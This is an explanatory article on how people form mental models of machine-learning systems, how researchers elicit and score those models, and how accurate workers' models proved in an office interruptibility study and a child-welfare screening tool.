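# Users' mental models of machine-learning systems: accuracy, formation and effect on control

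## What is a mental model of a learning system, and what makes one sound?

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system behaves or works, which they use to explain the system, predict it and decide what to do next. People form mental models of thermostats, tax offices and one another, as well as of machine-learning systems such as spam filters, music recommenders and chatbots. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary programs follow rules that somebody wrote. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, want to know what users believe about these systems, how accurate those beliefs are, and whether more accurate beliefs give users better control.

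Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers use "mental model" interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theory" and "sensemaking". The term's origin is therefore a useful place to start.

### From Craik's tide machine to Norman's calculators

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them to anticipate events. Craik thought it was enough for a model to match inputs to outputs. His example, as *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts, was Kelvin's tide predictor, a crank-driven machine of shafts and gears that gives the right tides although nothing inside it looks like the earth, the moon or the sea.

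Philip Johnson-Laird, author of *Mental Models* (1983), also required that the parts of a model relate to each other as the parts of the real situation do. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* illustrates this with a puzzle in which A is left of B, and B is right of C. Someone who hears this may picture the row A, C, B and conclude that A is left of C. But the row C, A, B fits the two statements just as well. The picture includes an order for A and C that the statements leave open. People who guess how a system works from its outputs are in much the same position.

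The cognitive scientist Donald Norman applied the idea to everyday devices, also in 1983, and distinguished the system itself from two models of it. The designer's conceptual model is an accurate and consistent account of the system that a designer or teacher works out. The user's mental model develops through use and only has to work well enough for the user's purposes. A researcher who studies users adds a third model, a reconstruction of the user's mental model. Elicitation is any method of getting a person's model into a form that others can examine, such as an interview, a drawing or a prediction test.

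According to Norman, users' models are incomplete, people forget parts of them, and people are poor at running them in their heads. Yet running a model is its purpose. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a National Academies report from the late 1980s, defines a mental model as knowledge good enough to let the user try out an action mentally before taking it. The same report gives examples of these limits even with pocket calculators, which are about as simple and fixed as computing devices get. Norman watched people press a calculator's clear key several times when once would do. Richard Mayer and Piraye Bayman asked students who regularly used calculators when the machine calculates a sum. Some predicted that it does so after a number key, others after the plus key, and others only after the equals key.

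### Sound, complete, or neither

A functional model is knowledge of how to use a system and what it does, while a structural model is knowledge of how and why the system produces its output. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, call these shallow and deep, and observe that a shallow model is not enough when something breaks. For example, a person can be good at using a computer but not know what to do when it will not switch on.

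Either kind of model is sound to the extent that what it contains is true, and complete to the extent that it covers the system. Suppose a spam filter scores each message on its words, the sender's past record and how many other people have marked similar mail as junk. Ana believes that the filter scores words. Her model is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the other two factors. Ben believes that the filter scores words, checks the sender, penalizes large attachments and obeys a blacklist maintained by hand at the mail company. His model is more complete than Ana's but less sound, because the last two beliefs are false. When a harmless note from a new address lands in the junk folder, Ana is baffled, while Ben has an explanation ready and may waste time shrinking attachments.

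Some parts of a mental model can also be sounder than others. In the early 1980s, people new to word processors often thought of them as typewriters. They therefore knew what to expect from the letter keys but misunderstood backspace and return.

### What a fictional phaser bank showed

Norman thought that a structural model helps people use a system, and argued in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986) that the right conceptual model can make a confusing task simple. The opposite intuition is equally strong, since almost everyone can dial an overseas number but almost nobody knows how the telephone exchange works. Kieras and Bovair set out both intuitions in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983) and ran experiments to test them, publishing a condensed version in 1984. Researchers on AI systems still cite this work.

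The device was a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four lights. The task was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people took part, twenty in each group. The rote group learned only the operating procedures. The model group first studied a diagram and a description, borrowed from *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired the starship Enterprise's "phaser bank". Power ran from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and the knob set which accumulator fed the phasers. After passing a quiz on this, the model group got the same training as the rote group, on two procedures for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

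The model group needed 194 seconds on average to learn a procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group. Over three tests, the model group used a correct procedure 80% of the time and the rote group 67%. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put needless steps into some of the procedures. A week later, the model group skipped those steps on 48% of the occasions when they could, compared with 16% for the rote group.

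Learning the diagram took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds of training over the ten procedures. Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, describes these times as roughly equal, although the first is about 50% longer. Of the model group's errors, 28% came from never pressing the firing button because the person had wrongly concluded that the device could not work, compared with 5% of the rote group's errors. When the phaser bank itself had failed, only 11% of the model group and 21% of the rote group handled it correctly a week later. Most people tried the other accumulator too, although the lights already showed that this would not work.

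In a follow-up, Kieras and Bovair gave ten people no procedures and asked them to work out how to operate the panel while thinking aloud. On the first pass through the malfunctions, the model group tried about 9 actions per situation and the rote group about 23. By the final pass both groups tried about 8, although three of the five rote participants ran out of time before their performance had settled. The rote group could largely catch up through trial and error because each fault produced the same behaviour every time.

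The description had combined an exciting story, some invented physics and the facts of what connects to what. To find out which of these helped, Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them in an experiment with thirty people. Some read about antimatter and dilithium crystals and learned nothing about the switches. Others learned which control was on which path, without the story and with the phaser bank renamed a "pulser". Kieras then counted the average number of actions people tried before they found a procedure.

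| | No story | *Star Trek* story and physics |
|---|---|---|
| **Not told what the controls connect to** | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| **Told what the controls connect to** | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Only the connections made a statistically significant difference, with the drop to 6.3. The experiment cannot rule out that the story helped a little, because the groups in the top row had just five people each. Kieras concluded from the drop that knowledge of how a system works helps a user only if it is specific enough to let the user infer exactly what to do. Earlier attempts to teach people how text editors work had almost all failed to show a benefit, and Kieras suspected that the lessons had been too general.

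### Why a learning system is harder to model

The phaser panel had a complete and correct diagram that fitted on one page. Kieras wrote a computer simulation, with about fifty if-then rules, that could work out the control settings from the diagram. Users of a learning system have nothing comparable. Kulesza and colleagues note that even the people who design and build such systems can have considerable trouble understanding them, so the designer's conceptual model, which Norman treated as the accurate one, is itself unreliable.

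Much of the difficulty in forming a sound mental model comes from the training data. Kulesza and colleagues describe intelligent agents as programs whose behaviour is not fully specified until they have learned from the user's own examples. An agent here is a system that acts for a user. In older studies it may be a recommender, while in recent ones it is usually a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that uses tools over many steps. Two people who install the same spam filter on the same day may have different filters a month later. No manual can describe both, and a trick that works on one may fail on the other.

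Many of the inputs are also invisible. To add difficulty, one component of the phaser panel, the secondary accumulator, had no light to show its condition. In a learning system, hidden inputs are normal. Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender that determined which artists were similar partly from the words people used about them, drawn from sources that included Facebook pages. Listeners don't see this information.

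Learning systems also involve chance. A filter's decision depends on an estimated probability, and a language model usually picks its next word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get two different answers. One bad answer from a chatbot therefore proves much less than one failed press on the panel, which meant that the phaser bank was dead if the right light was on.

Finally, a sound belief about a system can become false when the system retrains on new data or the company replaces it with a new version. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) describes the general problem in terms of interface design, where intelligent systems violate the old principles that output should be predictable and errors easy to correct.

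Together, these remove much of the advantage that trial and error had on the panel. Kieras's rule is also harder to apply. "It learns patterns from data" is true of every machine-learning system, so it may be closer to the dilithium crystals than to the wiring. It doesn't help the user work out which button to press. This extrapolates from a panel with a few switches, but it is a good reason to ask what a user could infer from any explanation.

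### Knowing how it works and knowing where it fails

Every learning system gets some cases right and others wrong, and the boundary between them is called its error boundary. Researchers can define this boundary mathematically. A user who knows where it is knows when to accept the system's output and when to check it.

Knowing where a system fails is different from knowing how it works. An engineer who wrote the spam filter's scoring routine may not know that it does badly on Portuguese invoices, because the weakness lies in the training examples rather than the routine. The office clerk who retrieves those invoices from the junk folder every Friday knows about the problem, but may not know that the filter scores messages at all. The clerk's functional model therefore includes a valuable piece of the error boundary that the engineer's sound structural model lacks. Eiband and colleagues reviewed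 the questions that 222 papers attribute to users and found both concerns, in questions such as "How does the system produce an output" and "Where does the model fail?"

On the phaser panel, the two kinds of knowledge were closely linked, because anyone who could read the diagram could in principle deduce what would happen if a booster failed. Even so, most people misjudged the failed phaser bank. Users of a learned system can seldom make such a deduction, so they have to find the boundary by watching the system fail or by being told.

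### What control means

Control over a learning system takes several forms, which draw on different knowledge. Personalizing means adjusting the system so that its output fits one user's aims or tastes, as when Ana teaches the filter to let gardening newsletters through. End-user debugging goes further, because the user deliberately corrects the system's reasoning. For example, if the filter begins to junk everything from Ana's bank because she once marked a batch of the bank's advertising as spam, she can debug it by working out the cause and undoing the marks. This requires some structural knowledge, and Kulesza and colleagues argue that once a system has learned from one person's data, only that person is in a position to do it.

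The remaining form of control is overriding or stopping the system. Ana can take the bank's letter out of the junk folder or switch the filter off. She can do this without knowing how the filter scores messages, but she has to suspect that the letter is there, which is knowledge of the error boundary. Someone who lacks this knowledge may over-rely on the system, accepting its output when it is wrong and they could have done better.

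Overriding also depends on seeing an output before any harm is done, which is less certain with agents. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to leave out. Passwords in those files may go to an outside company even though the code on the screen looks good.

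## How can a user's mental model be measured?

A programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read her password files has no reason to mention it, so researchers need ways to elicit such beliefs. Sanchez and colleagues group the methods into four families: talk led by the researcher, as in interviews; talk led by the participant, such as thinking aloud or teaching someone else about the system; structured judgments, such as comprehension questions and prediction tests; and things participants make, such as drawings or sorted cards.

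### From interviews to prediction tests

Interviews are the traditional method. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers typically learn about users' models from structured interviews, or from similar questions asked during another task, such as searching the web. An interview can reveal beliefs that the researcher never thought of, but it assumes that people can put what they know into words. A clerk who rescues Portuguese invoices from the junk folder every Friday may say only that the spam filter "plays up sometimes". Questions can also create beliefs, since a user who is asked whether the filter looks at attachments may start to think that it does.

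In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they use the system. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, used this method with people trying to work out how a program estimates a borrower's risk of default. One participant decided that credit history affected the estimate regardless of everything else, then came across an applicant who did not fit this rule. A questionnaire at the end would not have recorded this change of mind. However, talking takes effort and can alter how people perform on a demanding task, so only 6 of the 40 people in the supervised part of the study thought aloud.

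In teaching back, the participant explains the system as if to a newcomer. Participants have to put what they know in order, which makes gaps easier to see. But the method favours articulate people, and participants leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention.

Asking people to draw a system avoids some of the problems with asking them to describe it in words. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, cite several studies in which diagrams helped people understand complex, changing systems. Drawings are good for showing how a person thinks the parts of a system are connected, which was the knowledge that mattered on Kieras's phaser panel. They are less good for showing a probability, or a filter that behaves differently after retraining. People who have never wondered what is inside a chatbot will also draw something if a researcher asks them to, so a drawing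 may not reflect a mental model they already had.

Comprehension questions are much quicker to score. Asking "Which of these files can the agent read?" would expose the programmer's mistake in seconds, whereas an hour of open conversation might never reach it. However, the researcher has to know the right answers and guess in advance what people might get wrong. Multiple-choice questions also miss any belief that is not among the options.

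In a prediction test, people see a case and say what the system will do with it. The test suits functional models because people don't have to explain anything. If the cases include failures, it can also show where a person thinks the error boundary is. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which people judged the capabilities of a system that answers questions about pictures. The researchers manipulated some of the system's input to see whether its explanations would help people diagnose the resulting limitation. People had difficulty building an accurate model even in this simple case.

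A correct prediction doesn't show why the person made it. If a spam filter lets 95% of mail through, someone who always predicts "inbox" will be right 95% of the time while knowing almost nothing about how the filter works. Chromik and colleagues guarded against this by choosing loan applicants whose predicted risks ranged from 0% to 100%. Because a language model's answers vary, a fair test would have to ask people how often it will give a certain answer, and they may find that hard to judge for reasons largely unrelated to their mental model.

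Researchers can also watch what people do. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that the record of how someone plays a game with an AI is evidence about their mental model, in addition to what they consciously report. Behaviour shows which beliefs people act on, but different beliefs can lead to the same action. For example, Ana and Ben might both move a harmless email out of the junk folder, though only Ben thinks the filter put it there because of a large attachment.

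### What 88 studies were looking for

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's models of AI systems. Some of the studies aimed to evaluate people's understanding of one particular system, while others aimed to find out what people believe about a whole class of systems, such as voice assistants or "AI".

They also find that researchers look for more than functional and structural models. Some studies assume analogical models, in which people understand a system through its likeness to something familiar, as when newcomers treated word processors as typewriters. Others assume anthropomorphic models, in which people understand a system as a kind of person. Both are hard to score for soundness because a statement like "a chatbot is like a well-read assistant" is neither true nor false as it stands. A researcher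 can only check what someone infers from it, such as that the chatbot will summarize a report well (probably right) or will always admit when a task is beyond its ability (wrong).

The researcher may also have supplied the analogy. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions experiments that introduced a chatbot to users as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional, to test whether this changed how warm and competent it seemed. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) distinguishes between mapping a mental model, activating it and evaluating its content. An experiment that activates a model can show that the model affects behaviour, but not how many people would have thought of the system that way without the prompt.

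Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that the type of system and the habits of each research community shaped the choice of method more than theory did, especially for predictive and explainable AI and for self-driving and driver-assistance systems. If drivers seem to understand their cars better than lenders understand a risk score, the difference may therefore come partly from how the two research communities measure understanding. The review offers nine guidelines to make the choice of method more deliberate and the results easier to compare. Its findings suggest that researchers should decide whose mental model they want to measure, what it is a model of, and what kind of model it is before they choose a method.

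### Mental models and folk theories

The studies that ask about whole classes of systems are close to research on folk theories. A folk theory is an informal explanation of how some kind of thing works, usually shared by many people, such as the belief that phones listen to conversations to choose advertisements. A mental model belongs to one person and is usually about a system they have used. People can have a folk theory about a kind of system without having used one, and Chromik and colleagues point out that people form theories about how AI systems reach their predictions without ever having encountered one.

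*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay explanations of how the world works as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that professional scientists may not be so different. An interview that opens with "How does AI work?" may therefore elicit a theory that the person has picked up elsewhere or put together on the spot, and that theory may have little influence on how they use their own spam filter.

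The border between mental models and folk theories is not sharp, because a general theory about AI influences what someone expects from a new system. Sanchez and colleagues still list the difference as an open question. They also ask how mental models differ from sensemaking, which usually means the process of working out what is going on rather than the resulting picture.

### A score for soundness

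Kulesza and colleagues needed a single number for an experiment in which they taught half of 62 people how a music recommender works. They wrote six questions. Each described a goal, such as getting a station to play more music by artists similar to the Beatles, and offered four actions to choose from. Participants also reported how many of the four they could rule out before they answered. The researchers treated this as a measure of confidence from 1 to 4. (Nobody can rule out all four and still answer, so presumably 1 stands for none and 4 for three.)

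A right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as -1. The score multiplies each by its confidence and adds up the results:

score = c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + … + c₆k₆, where c is +1 or -1 and k is the confidence

Someone who gives right answers at confidence 4, 4, 3 and 2, and wrong answers at 4 and 1, scores 8, because the right answers add 13 and the wrong ones subtract 5. Scores can range from -24, for someone who gets every answer wrong with full confidence, to +24.

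Weighting answers by confidence distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a false belief. If Ana has no idea and guesses wrongly, she loses 1 point, whereas Ben loses 4 if he is certain of the same wrong answer. Counting right answers would give them the same score, although Ana's model is incomplete and Ben's is unsound.

But the weighting also mixes up what people know with how sure they are, as some made-up results show.

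| Answers | Number right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Six right, all at confidence 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Four right and two wrong, all at confidence 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Three right and three wrong, all at confidence 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Three right and three wrong, all at confidence 4 | 3 | 0 |

The person with two firmly held false beliefs scores higher than the person who answered everything correctly but hesitantly. A score of 0 can belong to someone who is unsure of everything or to someone who is sure of everything and wrong half the time. With four choices per question, a person who knows nothing and guesses every answer at confidence 1 will get 1.5 right and 4.5 wrong on average, for a score of -3 rather than 0.

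Kulesza and colleagues checked whether confidence was driving their main comparison by repeating it without the confidence weights. The difference between the taught and untaught groups was almost the same (on the first day, p = .004 with the weights and p = .003 without).

The check does not show whether the score is a sound measure of change. Kulesza and colleagues asked the same six questions again after five days and treated the rise or fall in each person's score as a change in the soundness of their mental model. Someone who gave six right answers at confidence 2 on the first day and the same six at confidence 3 on the last would gain 6 points without changing any of their answers.

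### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

Asking people how well they understand a system is far easier than testing them, but their answers can be misleading. Kulesza and colleagues also had participants rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale. On the first day, the untaught group averaged 4.5 and the taught group 5.6. Five days later the averages were 5.25 and 5.3, so the untaught group appeared to have caught up. Yet its scores on the six questions had not significantly improved, and the taught group was still well ahead.

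Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote detailed causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. A later calculation from two of the original studies puts the effect at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner,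 Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion for devices again in three studies with 607 people in total.

One likely cause is that people answer an easier question than the one the researcher meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Similarly, a user who rates their understanding of a chatbot highly may be rating their functional model, which could be quite good, while the researcher interprets the rating as a claim about structure.

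Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who receive explanations from an AI system. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of loan applicants, with a predicted risk of default for each. The explanations used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that assigns each input a share of the difference between a particular prediction and the average one. For example, the average risk was 32%, and having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's figure by 7 percentage points. Colours in the table showed which facts raised or lowered each prediction.

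Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 crowd workers took part online without a supervisor. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the inputs.

| Average self-rating after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
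| Writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting its output for eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing how many they had got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Perhaps most notably, after at most a few minutes with a table of unexplained predictions, the online group already claimed, on average, to know which inputs mattered more than others. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. On the eight test questions, the supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66. Both groups had learned only a little, since guessing would have produced about 1.9 correct answers (six questions had five options and two had three).

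Writing an explanation significantly lowered self-ratings only in the supervised group, which spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes in the online group. Taking the test did not lower either group's confidence. Most of the online group lost confidence only when they saw their results, which suggests that asking people to explain a system before they rate themselves does not reliably correct their ratings.

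A fall in ratings may also be partly a general loss of confidence. Psychologists had assumed that explaining a zipper shows people the gaps in what they know about zippers, but Meyers and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that people who tried to explain one also went on to claim less knowledge of how snow forms. The lenders' ratings may have fallen partly for the same reason. Their poor predictions are better evidence that they had overrated themselves, because the predictions don't depend on how they felt.

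AI may be making self-ratings even less reliable. Aslanov (2025), in the conference poster *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, reports that interacting with ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of understanding, as earlier experiments found for searching the internet. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up. If that is right, asking a chatbot how chatbots work could raise a user's confidence more than it improves their mental model.

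### Can scores from different methods be compared?

Hoffman and colleagues conclude from earlier research that different elicitation methods can converge on the same model. Sanchez and colleagues are more worried, because each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is. Methods do not always agree. In the loan study, self-ratings would have put the two groups in the wrong order. The supervised group's predictions were significantly closer to the truth than the online group's, but the supervised group rated their understanding lower (4.10 against 4.63) just before seeing their results.

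Even the results of a single test can look better or worse depending on how the researcher scores them. The supervised group got only about 36% of the questions exactly right. But most of the questions asked for a range of risk, such as 0–20% or 21–40%, and the group's answers were off by about one range on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Neither figure can be converted into points on Kulesza's scale from -24 to +24. Comparisons are much safer within a study, where everyone has taken the same test and only the training or the system differs.

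If a study is about control, its test also has to resemble what the user will need to do. Kulesza asked participants which action would bring about a certain result, which a person has to know to personalize a recommender. Those questions would not measure whether the same person could spot a bad output. To test that, a researcher would have to show people cases that the system gets wrong and see whether they expect the mistake.

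## How accurate are the models people form of predictive systems at work?

Researchers can rarely give people a prediction test during a working day, so in workplaces they mostly ask people how a system works and compare the answers with how it actually works. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) made a detailed comparison of this kind in a university's human resources department. They put screens outside four managers' offices, each showing a prediction of whether the manager was open to interruption. Over six weeks they repeatedly interviewed eight people who worked under those managers. None of the eight knew anything about programming or machine learning.

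### A red or green screen at the door

The staff already had their own ways of judging whether to knock on the manager's door. A closed door meant no. If the door was open, they listened for talking, then considered who was inside and what they were discussing. They would interrupt a chat about last night's football game, but not a business call. Some also checked the manager's online calendar to save a walk.

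The system used different evidence. During a three-month training period before the screens went up, each manager reported hourly how interruptible they were, while software recorded keyboard and mouse activity, which windows were in use, sound, and nearby wireless access points. A program then learned, separately for each manager, which patterns in these recordings best predicted the manager's answers. It had no information about the door, conversation topics or calendar appointments, and could not detect whether the manager was in the room.

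Tullio and colleagues estimated the system's accuracy by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating this with different parts. The predictions matched the managers' own reports 93.8% to 98.2% of the time, depending on the manager. Each manager's figure is based on only 58 to 163 reports.

The staff had a worse impression of the system. People who filled in a short survey at the door rated their agreement with the current prediction at 2.75 out of 5 on average. In 15 follow-up emails about particular visits, staff agreed with the screen eight times, found it too cautious five times, and twice described a manager who had left the office while the screen showed them as interruptible. A worker who thought the system was often wrong may therefore have been right. Staff wanted to know whether to visit a manager, but cross-validation measured how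 well the system reproduced the managers' reports.

Each screen showed a colour on a scale from green (interruptible) to red (not interruptible), with yellow for cases that could go either way. Four workers in one building saw only the colour, while four in the other also saw up to three of the features that contributed most to the current prediction, such as "talking detected". Tullio and colleagues expected the workers who saw the features to develop more accurate mental models.

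### Four theories of one system

The researchers interviewed workers once before the screens went up and four more times at intervals of about a week. They asked what the system could sense, which inputs mattered most, how it combined them, and how this fitted the worker's recent experiences. Workers had to describe the whole system again in each interview. They gave four types of description.

| How the worker thought the screen got its colour | Saw colour only | Saw colour and features |
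|---|---|---|
| A simple set of rules | 1 | 1 |
| The manager set it by remote control | 0 | 1 |
| A list of activities in order of priority | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison with an average | 2 | 1 |

The two workers who believed in simple rules imagined a checklist. In one version, the system first checked that the computer was on. It then checked whether the manager was on the phone, whether there were voices in the room and whether the calendar showed an event. If any of these last three was true, the screen turned red, and otherwise it stayed green. Neither worker could fully explain where the rules came from, although both assumed the training period was involved. Someone with this model would expect every phone call to turn the screen red, but the real system weighed several inputs together.

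Two other workers thought the system first recognized what the manager was doing, such as browsing the web or writing a large report, and then looked up how important that activity was. One of them, who had never studied machine learning, described the recognition step as "like a tree" of yes-or-no questions, which is a fair description of a decision tree, a standard machine-learning method. Both workers also added exceptions. One assumed that a calendar appointment overrode everything else, and the other explained why a screen sometimes flickered between colours by supposing that the system had a "confused" state.

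Apart from the worker who believed in the remote control, the remaining three came closest to the truth. They thought the system had learned during the training period how much typing, mouse movement and noise was normal for the manager, and compared current levels with that baseline, though one of them spoke only of a "calculation" based on past statistics. They were right that the system learned from history, that it combined inputs of different importance and that its output was a matter of degree. But the system had learned which readings went with each manager's own answers, and an unusually active manager isn't always busy. None of the eight workers described the system exactly.

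### The remote control

One worker believed throughout the study that the manager chose the screen's colour by hand from inside the office. This belief probably came from the window in which managers had reported their interruptibility during the training period. The worker took it for a control that changed the screen, although the window and the screens were never in use at the same time. The worker also doubted that a computer could take account of everything that makes a person interruptible, so a manager pressing a key was a simpler explanation.

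When the interviewer asked why the screen might be red when the manager was available, the worker suggested that the manager had finished a task but "hadn't hit the key". This worker was among those who saw the features, which could have revealed that the manager wasn't picking the colour by hand, since a manager doing so would not need a list of sensor readings. Instead, the worker decided that the features were there to justify the manager's choice and to help visitors decide whether to respect it.

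This theory was wrong but understandable. The department's office doors had ceramic tags, green on one side and red on the other, which people were supposed to turn over by hand to show whether they were available. Tullio and colleagues had based the screens on these tags. The managers had also told the system when they were interruptible, but only before the screens went up.

For everyday purposes, the theory worked about as well as the others, because red meant "probably don't knock" under all of them. It would cause more trouble when the worker wanted to change something. Someone who thinks the manager sets the colour will complain about a wrong one to the manager, who cannot set it. They may also not know that a microphone is picking up office conversations.

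### Fewer suspected sensors

Workers most often thought the system used the calendar, talking, and keyboard and mouse activity. Talking did affect the predictions for all four managers, and keyboard and mouse activity affected them for three. Workers were wrong about the calendar, except that a calendar window open on the screen influenced one manager's predictions.

As the weeks passed, workers named fewer sensors as suspected inputs. In the final week they named, on average, 1.75 of the sensors they had named in the first. The number of correct sensors they named barely changed, from 2.1 to 2.0, so a larger share of the sensors they named was correct. This increase was statistically significant between the first two interviews and the last three.

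Workers did not always have good reasons for ruling out a sensor. One correctly ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother", but the same reasoning would have ruled out the microphone, which the system did use. Another sensibly tested the system by having a conversation in her manager's office. She saw no change on the screen and concluded that the system did not use sound. She was wrong, possibly because other inputs outweighed the conversation.

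The workers' overall theories of the system hardly changed, perhaps because nothing on the screen showed how it combined its inputs. They added or dropped inputs and made exceptions for special cases, but a worker who began by thinking of the system as a set of rules continued to think of it that way. Several said at the end that they had little confidence in their explanations.

Workers who saw the features named about as many correct sensors as those who saw only the colour, and two of the three workers with the most accurate models were in the colour-only group. Except for the talking sensor, when workers learned of a new sensor from the screen, they almost always failed to mention it the following week.

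With four people in each group, however, the experiment could have detected only a very large benefit. The two groups also worked in different buildings for different managers, which could have hidden a difference or created one. Tullio and colleagues left out features that were too obscure to put into words, so even a worker who had memorized every feature on the screen would have had an incomplete model. For one manager, the features shown were enough for 86.5% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for the full set.

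The eight workers also had little reason to investigate. People completed 43 surveys at the doors, 29 of them in the first two weeks. They reported in only nine that they had relied on the screen to decide whether to interrupt. They rarely discussed the system with each other, and some worried that doing so would be "cheating". If the screen was wrong, the result was an awkward moment at the door.

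### Guessing a family's score

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied the people who run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania has used since 2016. When a teacher or relative reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener gathers information and runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. A score of 18 or more means an investigation unless the supervisor uses an override procedure.

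The tool draws on far more data than anyone could read during a call. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an analysis of decisions at the same hotline, the county's records contain hundreds of items about the people in a report, and the tool condenses them into a single score.

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Most had used the tool for years but knew very little about how it worked. One screener asked the interviewer to explain it. The county publishes documentation about the tool online, but the people in charge of the tool deliberately told staff very little. They feared that staff who understood it would enter data to get the scores they wanted.

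The staff therefore found their own ways to study the tool. They researched a family's history and bet informally on the score before running it. To find out how much a particular relative mattered, they ran the tool with and without that person. They also discussed surprising scores with each other, although the official procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to each case. They had much better opportunities to learn than the human resources staff did, because they could check a guess immediately and leaving out one relative is close to a controlled experiment.

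According to Kawakami and colleagues, the staff often predicted scores accurately, and most of their beliefs about what the tool used were right. The researchers checked the most common beliefs against the county's documentation.

| What workers believed | How the tool worked |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | True |
| A younger alleged victim raises the score | Largely true |
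| More people in the report raise the score | True of parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims, but a larger number of children lowers it |
| More contact with public services raises the score | True of juvenile probation and records of substance abuse, but records of neurotic disorders lower it, and the tool no longer uses welfare records |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | False since 2018 |

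The mistake about the number of people shows how a good method, learning from cases, can produce a false belief. One screener recalled a mother with no history at the agency. When staff added the father, who had children with other people well known to the agency, the tool recommended an automatic investigation. A screener who sees a few cases like this is likely to conclude that adding people raises the score. But the father's connections may have raised it in this case, and adding a child can lower it.

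At least two of the false beliefs had once been true. The tool used welfare records until November 2018, and it ignored the type of allegation until its developers added it that year at workers' request. Kawakami and colleagues name three people who doubted that the allegation mattered much or thought it did not. Two were supervisors, and all the supervisors had been in their jobs for at least five years, so they may have had a good model of an older version. Another worker told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then re-ran an old truancy case with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse and saw the score go up.

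The table also covers only the direction of each effect. Kawakami and colleagues could not establish whether workers had an accurate idea of how much each factor mattered, which they would need to explain a particular score. One screener admitted that she and her colleagues kept assuming a single factor was behind a score. A supervisor who reran the tool with no apparent change to the inputs had seen a score drop from 14 to 7, which no theory about families could explain.

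### Knowing what the score leaves out

The hotline staff had a more accurate idea of what the tool could not take into account. They knew that parents in a custody battle sometimes report each other repeatedly, and that the tool counts these "retaliation reports" like any others. In one case, a score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, whom the screener knew to be in jail and out of contact with the child. These workers knew some of the situations in which the tool errs without knowing its weights. Kawakami and colleagues cite supporting evidence from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which found that workers at the hotline could reliably detect and override erroneous scores.

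A score that looked wrong to a worker was not always a mistake. Workers mainly considered whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. A teenager who skips school may be in no immediate danger and still have a high chance of ending up in foster care.

Workers could also be wrong about their own use of the tool. One screener said that a score had never changed their recommendation. While researchers watched, the same screener switched from recommending no investigation to recommending one, and said the high score required it. The score was actually below the threshold for a mandatory investigation.

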